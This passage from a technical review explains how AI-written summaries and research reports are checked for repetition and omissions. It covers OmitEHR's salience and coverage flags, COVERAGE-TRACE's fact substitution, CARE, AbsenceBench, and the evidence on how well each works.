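Some newer agents try to coordinate the sections before or during writing. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes one that refines a compact plan of what to find out for the whole report, then assigns the sections. It continues researching each section within that plan and finishes with an editing pass to coordinate the text. It scored 55.25, 51.35 and 79.83 on three tests of research reports, ahead of the best of three commercial products by 0.30, 3.17 and 5.62 points. These scores rate reports as a whole, so they don't measure whether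 the plan or the editing reduced repetition.

*FS-Researcher* (2026) separates research from writing. One part of the system builds a shared collection of notes, and another writes the report from those notes alone, one section per session. The writing part checks each section once finished and the whole report at the end, and reopens any section where it finds a fault. The purpose was to get more explanation and analysis than in reports written in one go, which tended to read like lists of facts. Two sections can still use the same fact from the shared notes, but the final check could catch the repeat if its checklist covers repetition.

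Figures for repetition before and after merging notes are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from the news summaries that Ernst and colleagues traced, where merging equivalent passages reduced their number by about two-fifths. An agent's notes could contain a similar share of duplicates, but this doesn't show how many would end up in the report. Comparing pair scores for reports written from the same notes, with and without merging, would show this. The test would also need to count key points, since careless merging can delete a conflicting figure that looks like a duplicate.

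If the notes on heat pumps were merged, the subsidy would be a single entry, and the agent could assign it to the section on cost. The section on why households hesitate might still need to mention it, because some readers will open only that section, but a clause referring them to the cost section would be enough. Fan and colleagues similarly allow for some repetition by leaving the first and last paragraphs out of their scores, since introductions and conclusions are expected to repeat some of the body.

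## Finding what a summary left out

A reader can check a doubtful statement in a summary against the sources, but an omission leaves no statement to check. To find omissions, the reader has to decide which points in the sources the summary should include, then look for each one.

Language models have trouble noticing missing text even when they don't have to judge what is important. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models could identify missing lines. Each model received a poem, a list of numbers or a code change, along with a copy that lacked about a tenth of the lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. When the team instead inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, the three models tested found nearly all of them. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the attention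 mechanism, which links a model's output to pieces of its input, because a gap contains nothing to link to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation. Placeholders don't help in practice, though, because whoever adds them must already know where the gaps are.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness in LLM judges in 2026. They built 500 pairs of medical notes and planted an error in one note of each pair. When the error was an added or altered statement, eight versions of a judge scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs; guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt or taking repeated votes made little difference.

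Splitting the task into steps helped more. In one version, a model listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then checked separately whether the note contained each one. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that had the model follow the same procedure and allowed it to reason flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. Supplying the list accounted for about a third of the improvement in telling the paired notes apart, and requiring a verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. Both versions still missed most omissions, and they almost never caught a fact that was missing from its proper place in the note but appeared elsewhere in it.

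### Salience and coverage

A list of facts doesn't show which of them belong in the summary. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, therefore separate two judgements. Salience is the probability that a clinician would include a sentence from the notes in the summary. Coverage is whether the summary already contains it. Their system, OmitEHR, flags sentences that are high in salience and absent from the summary:

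candidate omissions = the K most salient sentences ∩ the sentences with coverage 0

The sign ∩ means that a sentence must belong to both groups. Each summary describes what happened during a hospital stay, and its sources are all the other notes from that stay, which total about 580 sentences on average.

OmitEHR learns salience from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past, since each one shows what its author chose to include. The team used 5,000 stays at one medical centre, with 2.9 million sentences in total. GPT-5-mini compared every sentence with the clinician's summary and gave it one of three labels:

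| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | supports no claim in the summary | 63.5% |
| 1 | supports a claim, but adds a value, time or method that the summary lacks | 30.5% |
| 2 | states the same fact as the summary | 5.9% |

A much smaller model then learned to predict, from the notes alone, whether a sentence would get a 1 or a 2.

One of the team's example sentences reads "Chronic bronchiectasis, presented with 3 days of worsening SOB." Bronchiectasis is a lasting widening of the airways, and SOB means shortness of breath. The clinician's summary names a flare of bronchiectasis as the most likely cause of the symptoms. The example sentence supports that claim but adds that the shortness of breath had been getting worse for three days, so it gets a 1. The model learns to rate such sentences highly.

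Suppose the same sentence appears in a new patient's notes, and a language model has written the summary. The salience model ranks the sentence among the top K, where K was 100 in the tests. An LLM judge then compares it with the new summary, using the same three labels. If the summary never mentions the lung condition, the judge labels the sentence 0 and it goes to the reviewer. If the summary mentions a flare of bronchiectasis, the judge labels the sentence 1 and the system drops it, even though the summary still omits the three days.

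OmitEHR is therefore better suited to finding missing topics than missing details. A similar system for shopping reports would accept a report that mentioned a trade-in offer but not its value. In the team's test, a quarter of the top 100 sentences got a 1 at this step.

### How well the flags held up

The team tested the salience model on 750 stays that were not in its training data. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen salient sentence above a randomly chosen non-salient one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

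| How sentences were ranked | AUROC |
|---|---|
| By length | 0.593 |
| By a simple model of word use | 0.767 |
| By GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.806 |
| By OmitEHR, each sentence alone | 0.825 |
| By OmitEHR, with the other sentences of the stay | 0.828 |

OmitEHR's lead over GPT-5-mini is less certain than it looks, because its training and test labels came from the same process. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, GPT-5-mini scored 0.857 and OmitEHR 0.820, a difference that could be due to chance. OmitEHR more clearly saves money. It sends only 100 sentences to a language model, so checking a summary cost $0.03 to $0.13, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model score every sentence.

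A review by two clinicians gives better evidence that the flags are useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries of 25 stays. For each summary, the clinicians assessed the top ten candidates from OmitEHR and the top ten from a version that used GPT-5-mini to judge salience, without knowing which system had produced which list.

| Confirmed omissions per summary, out of ten candidates | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini for salience |
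|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |

With both systems, the clinicians confirmed the top candidate for about half of the summaries. OmitEHR's advantage came from candidates further down the list.

The clinicians may have confirmed some omissions too readily. They had not treated the patients, so a language model wrote background for each candidate, and its prompt asked it to explain what the summary did not state. This applied to both systems, so it affects the totals more than the comparison between them. The lists also contained no decoys, which would have shown how often the clinicians confirmed a sentence that was not an omission.

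The review shows how many flags were right, but not how many omissions the system missed. Clinicians would have to read the full notes to find that out. On average, the top 100 sentences included only 52% of the sentences labelled salient, so nearly half never reached the coverage check. Some of these probably repeated facts from sentences that did reach it.

### Changing one fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* tests whether a summary depends on a given fact, but it doesn't select which facts to test. The method replaces the fact in the source with a plausible alternative and leaves the summary unchanged. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's words are with the original source and with the altered one, without generating any new text.

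ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(s_t | X, s_1 … s_(t−1))

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

S is the summary, which has T tokens, and s_t is the t-th token. X is the original source and X′ is the altered one. The model gives each token a probability p, based on the source and the summary's earlier tokens. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities so a long summary doesn't score lower just for having more tokens.

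One of the meetings in the test discussed how many primary schools were doing well. One summary gives the figure as "nearly three quarters", and the other gives only "a large share". The altered source changes the figure to "two thirds". Suppose each summary has ten tokens and the alteration changes the probability of only one of them. In the precise summary, the probability of "quarters" drops from 0.8 to 0.1, so Δ is log(0.8/0.1)/10, or about 0.21. In the vague summary, the probability of "large" drops from 0.20 to 0.18, so Δ is about 0.01. Δ is larger for the precise summary because the altered source contradicts its figure, while "a large share" fits both versions. A small Δ therefore suggests that the summary omits the fact.

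These probabilities are invented, but they show a drawback of averaging. In a 200-token summary, the same drop for "quarters" would give a Δ of only 0.01, like the vague summary's, so a cut-off chosen for short summaries would not work for long ones.

The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary contained the chosen fact and the other left it out or made it vaguer. With up to three replacements per fact, the four language models tested reached an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825. AUROC is the chance that the method scores a summary without the fact as more likely to be an omission than a summary with it. The best method that compared only the texts, a small model that predicts whether the summary implies the fact, reached 0.640. The comparison didn't test asking a leading 2026 model whether the summary contains the fact, so 0.640 may be easy to beat.

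The signal depends on changing the right fact. When the team used replacements meant for other examples, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553. Deleting the fact worked about as well as making a single replacement, so a user might not need to write replacements.

The method's main weakness is its sensitivity to wording. Language models tend to reuse a source's words, so replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source can make a summary containing "simple" less probable even though no fact has changed. To correct for this, the team measured the average effect of such harmless rewordings and subtracted it. AUROC then fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, below the text-only method's 0.640. These results aren't strictly comparable, because the corrected test used 76 of the pairs and a single replacement, but much of the method's advantage may come from shared wording. If so, a summary that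 covers a fact in its own words might appear to omit it.

Using several sources would cause another problem. If ten articles give the same figure and the method changes it in only one, the other nine still support the summary, so Δ stays small and a covered fact looks like an omission. A similar problem occurred in the test, where an automatic check found 12 faulty pairs, some because the replacement missed a place where the source repeated the fact. Excluding the faulty pairs barely changed the results. With ten articles, however, the method would first have to find every copy of the fact.

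The method also requires many calculations. Checking 100 facts with three replacements each would take 301 per summary. The test used at most 3,500 characters of each transcript, far less than the notes from a hospital stay.

### Who decides what belongs

OmitEHR takes its standard from past clinicians, so it also picks up their oversights. If doctors at a hospital rarely recorded that a patient lived alone, the model would learn to rank such sentences low and would seldom flag them.

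The two clinicians who reviewed OmitEHR's 250 candidates also disagreed with each other on 70 of them. When either of them rejected a candidate, it was usually because it was unimportant (82% of rejected candidates) and less often because the summary already covered it (37%). Some candidates were rejected for both reasons.

Language models can disagree about which facts matter and fail to recognise incomplete answers. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same facts, agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 in a test with written criteria, but that test used a different pair of models. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could distinguish complete from incomplete answers by medical chatbots, using clinicians' judgements as the standard. On one of its two datasets, AUROC was between 0.49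 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Few other fields have an archive like the one OmitEHR learned from. DiverseSumm needed a list of questions and answers for each news story. Someone comparing two phones has neither an archive nor such a list. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing among relevant facts by requiring every fact in the sources that is relevant to the user's question. This suits a thorough answer better than a short summary, which has to leave out some relevant facts. The method also ignores how reliable the sources are, so a text loses marks for leaving out a false claim.

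Dejl and colleagues compared three ways of finding missing facts and checked 50 results from each by hand. Splitting the texts into single statements and testing which ones imply others gave fully correct results in 48% of cases. Asking the same questions of the sources and the answer gave 66%, and a single prompt asking a model to list what was covered and what was missing gave 88%.

The single prompt asks for a list of facts rather than an overall score, which may explain why it succeeded when Fox and colleagues' judges did badly with one open question. On another dataset, with longer passages, the question method did better than the single prompt with three of the five models tested. The single prompt sometimes failed on that dataset to match a fact with the same fact in other words.

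### False alarms and repairs

A checker that flags nearly everything will miss few omissions. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, separated importance from coverage before OmitEHR did, using a language model to score every source sentence on both. They set the cut-offs so that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions should go unflagged. To achieve this, CARE had to flag 26% of the source sentences for short radiology reports, but 62% to 72% for three sets of longer documents, which would leave a reader most of the source to check.

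The coverage check reduces how much people have to read. On conversations between doctors and patients, the system showed 57% of the sentences when it selected by importance alone and 29% when it also checked coverage. OmitEHR's reviewers had only ten candidates to read per summary, about four of which both reviewers rejected, but OmitEHR offers no guarantee about the omissions it doesn't flag.

False-alarm rates may also be higher outside the laboratory. When Fox and colleagues ran their two methods on notes from commercial products, one flagged 22% and the other 44% of the notes in which an earlier check had confirmed no fault. The earlier check may have missed omissions in some of those notes.

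A flag improves a summary only if someone acts on it. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's flags. In the reviews with flags, the clinician or CARE marked 79.0% of the omissions, compared with 50.4% in reviews without them, and the reviews took no longer. Clinicians who had the flags highlighted 60.3% of the omissions themselves, and the increase from 50.4% could be due to chance. In an automatic check of the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the flags, so the study doesn't show that flagging led to better summaries.

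Lin and colleagues suggest returning OmitEHR's candidates to the model that wrote the summary, but they haven't tested this. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in *LongSumEval*. A language model writes 6 to 12 questions about a document and tries to answer them from the summary. The questions it can't answer become instructions for a revision. Coverage scores, which measure the share of such questions that the summary can answer, rose by up to 83.72% for summaries that had started out poor. However, the revision directly targets the measure used to judge it. Twelve questions are also very few for the longest documents in the study's datasets, which had about 27,000 words. A revision can also lose other points, as happened when research agents rewrote their reports.

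### Merged viewpoints

Neither OmitEHR nor *COVERAGE-TRACE* tests for blurred viewpoints. If one doctor's note attributes a patient's cough to pneumonia, another attributes it to bronchiectasis, and the summary mentions only "a lung condition", OmitEHR's judge could label both sentences 1 because each relates to that phrase. The system would then flag neither. *COVERAGE-TRACE* could in principle swap the two doctors' names in the notes and measure whether the summary becomes less probable. This would test whether the summary reflects which doctor held which view, but nobody appears to have tried it.

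The methods of Dejl and colleagues come closer, because the team tested them on passages that contradict each other. If an answer gives only one side, the methods should list the other as missing. They might also flag the phone summary that called battery life "acceptable", since that word matches neither reviewer's verdict. They would be less likely to flag a summary that reported both verdicts without naming the reviewers.
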